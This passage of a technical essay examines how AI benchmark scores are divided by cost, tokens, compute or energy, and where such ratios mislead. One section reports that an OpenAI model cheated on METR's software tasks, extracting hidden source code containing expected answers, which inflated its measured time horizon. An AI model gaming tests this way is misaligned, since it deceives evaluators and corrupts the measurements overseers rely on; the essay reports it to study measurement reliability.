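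Even the equal units of such an index come from the assumed curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a capability scale to models' average scores on many benchmarks, acknowledges that the benchmarks' weights are also partly arbitrary, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight without changing the underlying answers.

Elo ratings, which come from chess and rank players by their wins and losses, have the same weakness, but a simple conversion removes it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength. If two players have strengths γ₁ and γ₂, the first wins with probability γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂). Strength is a ratio scale because a player with zero strength always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent.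 In the usual convention, a 400-point Elo difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in strength. A model rated 1,000 that costs $1 has 1,000 Elo points per dollar, while a model rated 1,400 that costs $2 has only 700. But the second model has five times as much strength per dollar. Users still have to decide whether ten times the odds of winning is worth ten times as much to them.

Human time equivalents have a natural zero and a familiar unit. METR usually quotes its time horizon at a 50% chance of success, but that threshold is a choice. Fogelson and colleagues cite METR's finding that the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon. If that factor is the same for every model, switching to 80% only rescales the horizons, but if it varies, the switch can also change how models rank by horizon per dollar. It is also an open question whether an agent that can handle eight-hour tasks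 is worth twice as much as one limited to four-hour tasks.

METR describes another way to get human time, which also corrects for a badly scaled score. The evaluator finds how long a person would need to reach the agent's score, or how much that person would cost. Stretching or squeezing the score scale changes the agent's and the humans' results alike, so the human equivalent stays the same. This method requires measuring how human scores rise with time.

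The money value of completed work is the scale best suited to division, because it puts both parts of the ratio in dollars. If an agent does for $5 what a person would do for $200, the work is worth 40 times its cost. A ratio of 1 means breaking even. METR also proposes reporting the saving, here $195. Both figures depend on local wages and are hard to produce for work that nobody buys. The ratio is also misleading when an agent does more harm than good. An agent that causes $10 of damage scores −10 per dollar if it costs $1 and −2 if it costs $5, so spending more for the same damage gives a higher ratio.

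### The argument over natural units

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, February 2026) criticizes the practice of plotting benchmark scores over time and treating the slope as the speed of progress. This makes sense only if scores are proportional to what people care about. Most benchmarks mix different kinds of tasks, and whoever chooses and weights the tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. In Lizka's example, a 20-point gain on FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems, means that a model solved 60 more problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required.

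Lizka, who claims no real background in benchmarking or statistics, accepts such scores for roughly ranking models and for tracking milestones. Lizka is less worried about natural units, such as time horizons, agents' profits and how much AI speeds people up. On this view, score per dollar is harder to justify than a simple ranking, because it depends on the size of every score. But Lizka also notes that ratios can sometimes cancel out doubtful units. Comparing what two models cost to run at the same score doesn't require knowing how much a point is worth, though the comparison loses its meaning once every model is near the maximum score.

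Schools and employers mostly use exam marks to rank candidates or set a pass mark, and both uses need only the order of the marks. The fact that marks work well enough for people therefore doesn't show that ordinary AI scores can be divided. In a comment on the essay, Clara Torres Latorre replied that researchers had already tried to improve matters, and pointed to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which arranges the demands of tasks along general scales. She compared it to an IQ test rather than a school exam, with more predictive power. That would be a real gain, but predicting well doesn't by itself give a scale a true zero, and although IQ predicts many things, an IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70.

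Researchers can at least test whether a scale behaves like a ratio scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) measures how well models continue sequences of varying complexity, using other language models as reference machines to set the difficulty. On a ratio scale, changing the reference machine should only change the unit, as switching from kelvin to rankine does. If the change also adds a constant, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit, the zero is arbitrary. Two of the twelve tested models had abilities near zero under every machine, which makes a line through zero easier to fit. Without those two, abilities measured with different machines correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, and the fitted lines were still compatible with passing through zero. The intervals were wide because there were so few models, and the paper presents this only as an empirical check. Developers of other indices could run the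 same check.

### Accuracy or errors removed

Even when a scale has a meaningful zero, the same results can favor different models depending on how the evaluator expresses them. Suppose model X gets each step of a task right 90% of the time for $1, and model Y does so 99.9% of the time for $2. The table shows three measures. "Nines of reliability" is −log₁₀ of the error rate, so 90% accuracy is one nine and 99.9% is three. The last row gives the number of independent steps at which a model's chance of a flawless run drops to one half.

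| Measure | X | Y | X per dollar | Y per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 99.9% | 90 | 50 |
| Nines of reliability | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Steps at even odds | 6.6 | 693 | 6.6 | 346 |

X has the higher accuracy per dollar, and Y scores higher on the other two ratios, by a factor of more than 50 on the last. All three measures have a zero and are calculated from the same two error rates. A user who handles each answer separately and loses a fixed amount for each mistake should use accuracy, preferably in a net benefit calculation. The number of steps suits someone who needs long unsupervised runs. Nines suit a user who can recognise a right answer and buys several independent attempts at once, because two attempts square the error rate and so double the nines.

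Fogelson and colleagues use this choice of scale to ask what more computing power buys. They begin with the loss L, roughly the negative logarithm of the probability that a model produces the right next token. Loss falls with training compute K as L = aK^(−α), where a and α are constants. If an answer needs T tokens and each is right or wrong independently, then

accuracy = e^(−LT), and for small errors, error ≈ LT = aT × K^(−α).

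Taking logarithms gives log(1 / error) ≈ α log K − log(aT), so multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of nines. Under a published estimate of α, halving the error takes about 90 times the training compute. Starting from 90% accuracy, the first 90-fold increase adds 5 percentage points, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, while each adds 0.3 nines. Adding one full nine takes about three million times the compute. The number of nines gained per unit of compute therefore also falls sharply, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart does not mean constant value for money. However, a developer can spread the cost of training over every later use of the model.

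The choice of scale also affects whether outspending a rival gives a developer a lasting lead. Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if better hardware and algorithms eventually let a developer with a fixed budget close the gap on a rival whose spending grows exponentially. Every metric with a ceiling is meek, including accuracy. Nines and time horizons have no ceiling, and the gap on them can persist or grow.

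Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizons, assuming two developers who were level when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Under their published constants, the higher-spending developer would succeed on about 96% of one-hour tasks in March 2028, and the fixed-budget developer on 69%. Five years later, both would exceed 97%, narrowing the gap from 26 points to under 3, while the gap between their time horizons would grow from about 35 hours to some 14,000. They stress that these are stylised estimates, not forecasts. The argument is theoretical, but it shows that whether a gap is reported as closing or widening may depend on the metric.

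Nines are hard to measure well because, near 100%, a small change in accuracy can change them greatly. On a test of 100 questions, 98 right answers correspond to 1.7 nines, 99 to 2 nines, and 100 to infinitely many. If one answer in the official key is wrong, a perfect model will score 99%, and the evaluator will credit it with two nines instead of infinitely many.

### How uncertainty in the score reaches the ratio

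Dividing a score by a cost does not reduce the uncertainty in the score. If the score could be off by a factor of three, so could the ratio, even when the cost is known exactly. METR (2026) published an extreme case in June, after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three rules for scoring attempts that involved cheating. The last column below divides each result by an invented cost of $50.

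| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (95% interval) | Hours per dollar at $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 0.23 (0.10 to 0.80) |
| Discarded | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 1.4 (0.26 to 228) |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | over 5.4 |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The intervals don't cover this difference because each assumes one scoring rule. Under the standard rule, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it thinks Sol is not far beyond the best existing models, which counts against the highest figure. An evaluator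 who discards the cheating attempts must also remove their cost, or the denominator will include spending on runs excluded from the score.

Scores from model judges, which grade answers that have no single correct form, have a less visible problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that the usual way to calculate an interval, by resampling the test questions, ignores variation between judges and makes the interval 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow. When two systems are next to each other in the true top ten, a single judge puts them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, little better than chance. Judges on public benchmarks also tended to give longer answers higher marks, and length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variation between systems. Dividing such a score by the number of tokens puts length into both halves of the ratio. The correlation between length and score almost disappeared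 on questions with explicit limits on format and length.

### Checks before dividing

An evaluation should explain its choice of zero point. A good choice is whatever the user would get without the system, such as random guessing, no answer, or the results of a free tool already in place. Safety scores also need a justified zero point, since a model rarely fails every time even without a safeguard.

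Contamination, where test questions or their answers have leaked into a model's training data, is especially harmful to a ratio because it raises the score at no extra running cost. Suppose a small model costs $0.50 to run on a benchmark and can solve 30% of the problems, but has memorised the answers to another 20%. Its ratio rises from 60 to 100 points per dollar. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the model's benchmark score with its score on problems of similar difficulty written after its training ended.

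When a benchmark is saturated, most systems score near the maximum. If every model scores between 97% and 99%, ranking models by score per dollar is almost the same as ranking them by price. When a benchmark is far too hard, one lucky success can double a model's score and therefore its ratio. In both cases, evaluators need tasks of more suitable difficulty before they compute a ratio.

The last check is to rescale the score in every way a reasonable critic might propose and see whether the conclusion holds. An evaluator can try a different zero, change the mix of easy and hard tasks, or replace accuracy with nines. Different conclusions from the same data can fare differently: Zhu's ranking of models survived a change of benchmarks, but the measured decline in price did not. If one system scores higher and costs less, it stays ahead under any rescaling that keeps the order and leaves the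 scores positive. Otherwise, the evaluator can calculate the zero at which two systems tie:

z = (s_A × C_B − s_B × C_A) / (C_B − C_A).

For the two models on the four-option test, this is (40 × 2 − 70 × 1) / (2 − 1), or 10 points. A leads if the zero is below 10% and B leads if it is above. They would tie on a test with ten options, where guessing earns 10%. With four options, A wins if the zero is 0% and B wins if it is 25%, so the evaluator should publish both results and the reason for preferring one.

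## Measuring the denominator: money, tokens, compute and energy

Money, tokens, arithmetic operations and joules all have a true zero, so dividing by them doesn't raise the problems of scale that scores do. The hard part is deciding what to count. A single test run has a list price, an amount the buyer paid, a cost to the provider, a token count, an operation count and an amount of electricity used, and the ranking of two systems can depend on which of these the evaluator chooses.

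| Denominator | What it measures | Who can observe it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | Tokens multiplied by posted rates | Anyone with the token log | Ignoring discounts or the date |
| Price paid | The buyer's bill | The buyer | Assuming that others would pay the same |
| Provider's cost | Hardware, electricity and staff | The provider | Using the list price in its place |
| Tokens | Text read and written | The provider, and the buyer through the bill | Comparing counts from different tokenisers |
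| Compute | Arithmetic operations | The provider, or anyone who runs an open model | Inferring it from tokens |
| Energy | Electricity used | Whoever has access to the hardware | Comparing one system's chip with another's whole server |

### List price, price paid and provider's cost

Most published costs are logged tokens multiplied by list prices. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) records OpenAI's standard output prices on 24 September 2026, which ranged from $4.50 per million tokens for GPT-5.4 Mini to $180 for GPT-5.5 Pro. These rates leave out input tokens, discounts for cached and batched requests, and tool fees. The date also matters. On that day, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1 and $8 for its successor, o3.

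Caching matters most for agents. At every step, an agent sends the model the whole history of its work, and the provider can store the part it has already processed and charge much less for reading it again. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) measured how this affects the bill. The study gave the open-weight model Kimi K3 five programming tasks from real software projects. It tested twelve descriptions of each task at three settings for how much the model thinks, and ran every combination fifteen times, for 2,700 runs.

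| Kind of token | Share of tokens, low effort | Share of spending, low effort | Share of tokens, maximum effort | Share of spending, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 6.6% | 19.6% | 3.1% | 12.3% |
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% | 94.4% | 37.6% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% | 2.5% | 50.0% |

Dividing each share of spending by the matching share of tokens gives the relative prices. An output token cost about 5 times as much as a fresh input token and 50 times as much as a cached one. If the provider had charged the full input price for cached tokens, the low-effort runs would have cost about 3.4 times as much, and output would have made up 16% of the bill instead of 54%. An evaluator who ignores caching can therefore overstate an agent's cost several times over.

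The average token also cost about a quarter less at maximum effort than at low effort, mainly because a larger share of tokens came from the cache. So there is no fixed rate for converting tokens into dollars, even for one model on one price list. Smékal warns that these percentages depend on prices and how often the cache is used, and don't carry over to other models.

Providers rarely publish what a request costs them. The list price includes a margin, which can depend on how good the model is and how many rivals it has. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reasoning models have sold for 10 to 80 times as much per token as other models. The price then fell within two quarters from 83 times that of the alternatives to about half. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes the fall to competition from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. R1 may also have been cheaper to run, so the fall doesn't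 show how large the earlier margins were.

Suppose a provider spends $0.50 per task on each of two models. The weaker one scores 40% and sells for $1 per task. The stronger one scores 80% and, because it has no rival, sells for $4. The weaker model gets 40 points per dollar of price and the stronger one 20, even though the stronger one gets twice as many points per dollar of cost. If a rival then forces the stronger model's price down to $1, its score per dollar of price quadruples without any change to the model.

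Price is still the right denominator for a buyer, who has to pay the seller's margin. Someone studying technical progress has more reason to distrust it, because the seller bases that margin on the model's capability, which is the ratio's numerator.

Prices can also be below cost. The price list that Saad-Falcon and colleagues took from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, put Qwen3-4B at zero in August 2025. Its score per dollar was therefore infinite, though running it still used electricity. The same list priced a million output tokens at $0.124 for Qwen3-14B and $0.138 for Qwen3-8B, although the larger model needs roughly 1.75 times as much computation per token.

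### How prices can reverse the order of two tasks

Input and output tokens have different prices, so the cheaper of two tasks can become the more expensive one when the price list changes. Wang (2026), in *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing*, proves this for the lowest expected spending that achieves a given quality. Let α be the price of an input token and β the price of an output token. A task that uses Q input tokens and R output tokens costs αQ + βR. If task 1 uses more input and task 2 uses more output, they cost the same when

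α / β = (R₂ − R₁) / (Q₁ − Q₂).

Below this value, input is relatively cheap and task 1 costs less. Above it, task 2 does. (Wang's statement of the theorem has the two cases the wrong way round, but the proof has them right.)

For example, suppose that summarising a long report takes 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, while writing an essay takes 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. The summary uses 9,000 more input tokens and the essay uses 1,500 more output tokens, so the two tasks cost the same when the price of an input token is one sixth that of an output token.

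| Input price per million | Output price per million | 1,000 summaries | 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $12.00 | $36.00 | $27.00 |
| $1.50 | $12.00 | $21.00 | $25.50 |

Halving the input price makes the summaries cheaper than the essays. A summary still uses 3.5 times as many tokens as an essay, so a buyer can't tell from the total number of tokens which task costs less. The same applies to two models doing the same task if one uses more input tokens and the other more output tokens. Two evaluators with different price lists could then publish opposite cost rankings from identical logs.

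### Fewer calls, higher bills

Engineers often track quantities that are easier to count than money, such as the number of calls to the model or the length of each prompt. Sourati, Liu and colleagues found in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) that these can move in the opposite direction to spending. They tested agents that answer questions using files, databases and documents, on 1,514 tasks with seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

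One technique they tested, a semantic layer, puts a prepared description of the data into the prompt. Agents with this description needed 22% to 30% fewer calls, but including it in every prompt multiplied spending per task by 1.1 to 1.9. For the three strongest models, accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points and spending rose 1.86-fold. Their accuracy per call therefore rose by more than a quarter, while their accuracy per dollar fell by nearly half.

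Another technique, compaction, replaces the agent's growing history with a short memory that the model rewrites after each step. With compaction, prompts grew to about three times their initial size instead of fourteen. But each rewrite required another call, so total input barely changed. Output grew 2.3- to 3.5-fold, and spending rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. Judging cost by prompt length would have wrongly suggested a saving.

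### Tokens, tokenisers and hidden reasoning

Token counts are easy to obtain and don't change when a provider changes its prices. But different model families use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models write the same answer, and the first model's tokeniser splits it into 2,500 tokens and the second's into 3,000. The second model will appear a sixth less efficient per token. An evaluator can avoid this by counting characters, or by running every answer through the same tokeniser.

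That works only for text the evaluator can see. Providers of reasoning models often charge for the reasoning without showing it in full, so the buyer has to rely on the provider's count. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that the model with the lower list price actually cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons between models on a task. The cost of repeating the same query also varied substantially.

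The amount of hidden reasoning depends on settings that an evaluator may not have chosen. *The Price of Thinking* documents that models, even those from the same provider, have different defaults when a request doesn't specify how much to think. The documented default for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was high effort. An evaluator who leaves the setting blank for two models may be comparing one at high effort with another at low effort.

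Token counts are also a poor guide to computation. As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each active parameter, meaning each internal number the model uses for that token. A model with 4 billion active parameters that writes 10,000 tokens performs about 80 trillion operations. A model with 32 billion that writes 2,000 tokens performs about 128 trillion, which is more operations for a fifth as many tokens. Wang uses tokens as a stand-in for computing time but assumes a fixed system, an assumption that fails when comparing models of different sizes.

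### Compute

Counting operations directly would solve this problem, but it requires knowing the model's size and structure. Saad-Falcon and colleagues could log the operations per query for the open models they ran on their own hardware. Providers of closed models rarely disclose how many parameters are active or how much computation a request takes. Outsiders sometimes estimate the computation from the price or response time, but the price includes an unknown margin, and the response time depends partly on how busy the servers are.

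Even an exact count of operations doesn't show how much energy each one uses. Developers can reduce the precision of a model's internal numbers from 16 bits to 4, which makes each operation use less energy but also makes it slightly less accurate. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues did this to Qwen3-14B, its accuracy on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, fell from 54.5% to 49.0%, and its energy use fell by a factor of 3.23. If the model performed the same number of operations in both cases, its accuracy per operation fell by a tenth while its accuracy per joule nearly tripled.

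### Where an energy measurement stops

Measuring energy use requires deciding which equipment to include. The narrowest measurement covers only the accelerator, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic. A wider one covers the whole computer, including its main processor, memory and fans. A data centre also uses electricity for cooling and for converting power, and its machines draw power while they wait for requests.

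Where energy is measured can change which system appears more efficient. Suppose two systems answer equally well and equally fast. System A's accelerator draws 200 watts and the rest of its server draws 300, while system B's accelerator draws 300 watts and the rest of its server draws 100. A uses a third less energy at the accelerator, but B uses a fifth less at the wall socket, where it draws 400 watts to A's 500.

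Saad-Falcon and colleagues measure only the accelerator's power on Nvidia and AMD hardware, and only the power of the graphics part of the chip on Apple computers. This makes the comparison between manufacturers fairer, but the results leave out much of the electricity each answer requires.

### How *Intelligence per Watt* measured power

*Intelligence per Watt* examines whether small models on personal machines could do some of the work that data centres do now. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters, mainly from the Qwen3, GPT-OSS, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0 families. They used two older models, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to measure progress over time. The hardware ranged from Apple's M4 Max, a chip for personal computers, to data-centre accelerators such as Nvidia's B200 and SambaNova's SN40L.

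The study drew about a million queries in equal parts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT prompts, and NaturalReasoning, a set of reasoning questions. It took another 38,500 from two knowledge tests, MMLU Pro and SuperGPQA. On the chat prompts, a model counted as accurate if a judge model rated its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. "Accuracy" therefore combines correct answers with wins and ties against Qwen3-235B.

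The researchers sampled power every 50 milliseconds through the manufacturers' software and added up the readings over time to get energy. They sent queries to the machine one at a time, ran each query ten times, and averaged the results. They acknowledge that such readings can be off by 10% to 15%, but argue that comparisons between configurations remain consistent.

The comparisons are more reliable when the difference is large. Running the same Qwen3 models, the B200 had 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of the M4 Max. If the software understated the B200's power by 15% and overstated the M4 Max's by 15%, the true ratio would be only about 1.03. The same errors would reduce a fivefold gain to about fourfold.

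The study's main trend is a gain of that size, a 5.3-fold rise in accuracy per watt between 2023 and 2025. The published table gives accuracy and accuracy per watt for the best local model and machine of each year, so dividing accuracy by accuracy per watt gives the power.

| Year | Model and machine | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.000792 | 293 W |
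| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Accuracy rose 3.1-fold and power fell 1.7-fold, which together give the 5.3-fold gain. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy to better models and the fall in power to better hardware. But each row combines one model with one machine, and the power a machine draws also depends on the model it runs.

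Applied to the study's figures for the M4 Max, the same division gives about 353 watts with any of four Qwen3 models, twice the power with GPT-OSS-120B. The method seems sound, since it gives about 253 watts for the B200, close to the 255 that the paper reports directly. If the M4 Max had drawn 353 watts with GPT-OSS-120B, it would have used more power than the 2023 machine, and accuracy per watt would have risen only about 2.5-fold. Some of the 1.7-fold gain credited to hardware may therefore come from the choice of model.

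### Watts and joules

A watt is a rate, one joule per second, so accuracy per watt doesn't reflect how long an answer takes. Suppose two chips run the same model with 60% accuracy. The first draws 200 watts and answers in 10 seconds, using 2,000 joules. The second draws 100 watts but takes 100 seconds, using 10,000 joules. The second chip has twice the accuracy per watt (0.006 versus 0.003) but uses five times as much energy per answer.

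Serving many users at once has the opposite effect. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran 64 queries at once on a B200 instead of one, its power rose from 255 to 883 watts, but the energy per query for Qwen3-8B fell from 6,449 joules to 548, a saving of more than 90%. Accuracy didn't change, so accuracy per joule rose almost twelvefold, while accuracy per watt fell to less than a third of its earlier value. Someone trying to maximise accuracy per watt would therefore avoid running queries together, despite the energy it saves.

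Saad-Falcon and colleagues report accuracy per watt, which suits devices that can shed only limited heat, such as laptops. They also report accuracy per joule, which suits anyone with an energy budget because it includes the time a user waits for the answer.

Progress also looks different under the two measures. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to a 5.9-fold gain from hardware and a gain of about 3.1-fold from models. Hardware contributes more here because newer accelerators are faster and also draw less power. The 18-fold gain covers only 16 months, from April 2024 to August 2025, so the two breakdowns aren't strictly comparable.

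According to the paper, its relative rankings hold whichever measure is used, but its tables show an exception. On the B200, Qwen3-32B leads Qwen3-8B by about a fifth in accuracy per watt, but Qwen3-8B leads by almost half in accuracy per joule. The two models draw nearly the same power, so Qwen3-32B leads per watt because it is more accurate, while Qwen3-8B uses less energy because it finishes sooner.

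Accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule can differ widely, as a test of Qwen3-4B at 4-bit precision shows. An iPhone 16 Pro drew 9.5 watts and took 36.8 seconds per query, while an M4 Max drew 240 watts and took 3.5 seconds. The phone used about 350 joules per query, compared with 840 for the M4 Max. Its accuracy was lower, at 38.0% versus 44.5%, but its accuracy per joule was about twice as high. The paper puts the phone's lead in accuracy per watt at roughly 7-fold, but the listed accuracy and power imply a lead of about 22-fold. Readers can spot this discrepancy only because the paper also lists accuracy and power separately.

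Different denominators sometimes give similar results. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80.2 million queries, sending some to four small models on the M4 Max and the rest to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. With a router that picked the right model 80% of the time, this mix used 64% less energy, 62% less compute and 59% less money than sending every query to the large model. Most of the saving came from using much smaller models, which reduces all three.

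### What to record

An evaluator who publishes a ratio should describe its denominator in enough detail for others to recalculate it. The table gives an invented example for an agent tested on 100 tasks.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | US dollars per attempt at list prices, with fresh input, cached input and output tokens logged separately |
| Boundary | Includes all calls to the model and web-search fees; excludes grading and staff time |
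| Date | Runs on 3 to 5 September 2026, at the prices posted on 3 September |
| Runs | The same 400 attempts that produced the score, at high effort, with a limit of 120 steps |
| Failed attempts | All 180 included, 12 of which reached the limit |

An evaluator reporting energy should state the boundary of the measurement (the accelerator, the server or the whole data centre) and how many queries the machine handled at once. For compute, the evaluator should state whether the number of operations comes from a log or an estimate. An evaluator who applies recent token counts to earlier years, as Zhu's index does, should note this in the entry for the date.

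Small changes in setup can change spending without changing the score, which is another reason to take both from the same runs. Smékal found that shortening a detailed task description to a brief account of what the user wanted raised spending by 29.7% on average, and by 115% on one task, but had no measurable effect on how often the agent succeeded. Even with an identical description and setting, repeated runs typically varied in cost by a factor of about 1.34, so evaluators should log every attempt instead of relying on one typical run.

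Failed attempts belong in the total because they can account for most of the spending, as they did in Irregular's tests. The evaluator's limit on the length of a run can also skew a comparison. Smékal at first stopped every run after 60 turns, which cut off agents with sparse descriptions most often because they needed more turns. With a limit of 120 turns, 108 of the 112 affected runs succeeded. Keeping the lower limit would have understated both the success rate and the spending.

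Evaluators should also publish the quantities used to calculate any total. Readers can recalculate the cost under a different price list if they have separate counts of fresh input, cached input and output tokens for each attempt. Power readings and response times let them calculate both accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule.

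## When the score depends on the spending

Many AI systems score higher when someone spends more on running them, so one model's score per dollar can differ greatly between operating points. Suppose a model scores 10% when an evaluator spends $0.01 per task, 40% at $1 and 70% at $100. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 15 percentage points, so the score-cost curve is

s(x) = 0.40 + 0.15 × log₁₀ x,

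where x is the spending in dollars and s is the share of tasks solved.

| Spending per task | Score | Score per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| $1 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| $100 | 0.70 | 0.007 |

The ratio falls by a factor of more than 1,400 even though the model stays the same. An evaluator who looked for the budget with the best ratio would choose $0.01, where the model fails nine tasks in ten. Testing more budgets would make the choice worse, because on any curve of this shape the ratio peaks at about 2.7 times the spending at which the score first rises above zero. Here the peak is at $0.006 per task, where the model scores 6.5%.

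Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a second model scores 10 points higher than this one at every budget. If one evaluator tests the better model at $1 and another tests the weaker one at $0.01, the ratios are 0.5 and 10, and the weaker model appears 20 times as efficient.

### How much extra spending helps

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how the scores of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks changed with the number of tokens used. Their main experiment used three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The five main benchmarks were TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software), FrontierMath, HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields).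 The researchers added existing results from two security tests: a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string, and The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network.

On the main benchmarks, each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. Each attempt had a limit of 999 submitted answers and 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the history grew too long, the model summarised it and continued. In the feedback condition, the model was told after each submission whether the answer was correct, and the attempt ended with the first fully correct answer. In the other condition, it was told only that its answer had been saved.

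| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied greatly between models. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the extra budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On FrontierMath the models averaged about 62% at the full budget, so ten times the tokens raised the score by roughly a quarter and cut the score per token of budget to about an eighth.

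McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having levelled off if it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving.

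A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. To save tokens, the researchers had a judge model end any attempt after at least three consecutive submissions with essentially the same answer. On SWE-Bench Pro without feedback, this rule ended 92% of attempts and only 8% ran out of tokens, so a larger budget could not have helped most attempts. McFadyen and colleagues warn that other scaffolds might produce larger gains. They also had only 12 FrontierMath problems, some of which newer models may have seen in training.

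The no-feedback scores also count only the best submission from each attempt, so a user who can't tell which submission is best would do less well than the scores suggest. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks.

An evaluator can use the same total budget for one long attempt or several short ones. Splitting it into ten attempts and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose by only 3 points, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse than with a single long attempt. A score-cost curve therefore depends on how the evaluator divides the budget as well as its total size.

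Readers often can't tell which point on the curve a published score comes from. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources that describe evaluations on these benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit.

### Cheaper solutions or more tasks solved

A newer model can have a better curve because it needs fewer tokens for the same tasks, because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, or because it fails less often. McFadyen and colleagues measured each of these separately. They counted a task as solvable by a model if at least two attempts succeeded. For those tasks, they recorded how many output tokens a solution took and what share of attempts succeeded.

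Newer models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. From the oldest model to the newest, the chance of reaching a task of average difficulty rose by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 49 on the capture-the-flag challenges, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models also succeeded more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench.

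Token savings were less consistent. By the same comparison, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens per solution on the capture-the-flag challenges, half as many on HealthBench, two-thirds as many on TerminalBench, and four-fifths as many on SWE-Bench Pro. There was no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models tend to solve harder tasks, which could hide some savings, but the results were similar for tasks that every model could solve.

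An evaluator who tracked only tokens per solved problem would have seen little progress on FrontierMath, even though the newest models could solve many problems that the oldest could not.

### METR's ways to summarise a curve

METR's taxonomy, published in July 2026, compares an agent's score-cost curve, s_A(x), with that of people doing the same task, s_H(x). To see how its metrics differ, suppose the agent is the model from the start of this section, and people score 10% for $1, 40% for $10, 70% for $100 and 100% for $1,000. The human curve is s_H(x) = 0.10 + 0.30 × log₁₀ x. In the table, x_A(s) and x_H(s) are the lowest costs at which the agent and people reach a score s.

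| Metric | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed expenditure | s_A(x) at a chosen x | 55% at $10 |
| Expenditure at fixed score | x_A(s) = min {x : s_A(x) ≥ s} | $100 for 70% |
| Returns to expenditure | rise in s_A for each tenfold increase in x | 15 points |
| Human-relative cost at fixed score | x_H(s) / x_A(s) | 10 at a score of 40% |
| Expenditure saving | max over x of x_H(s_A(x)) − x | $25 |
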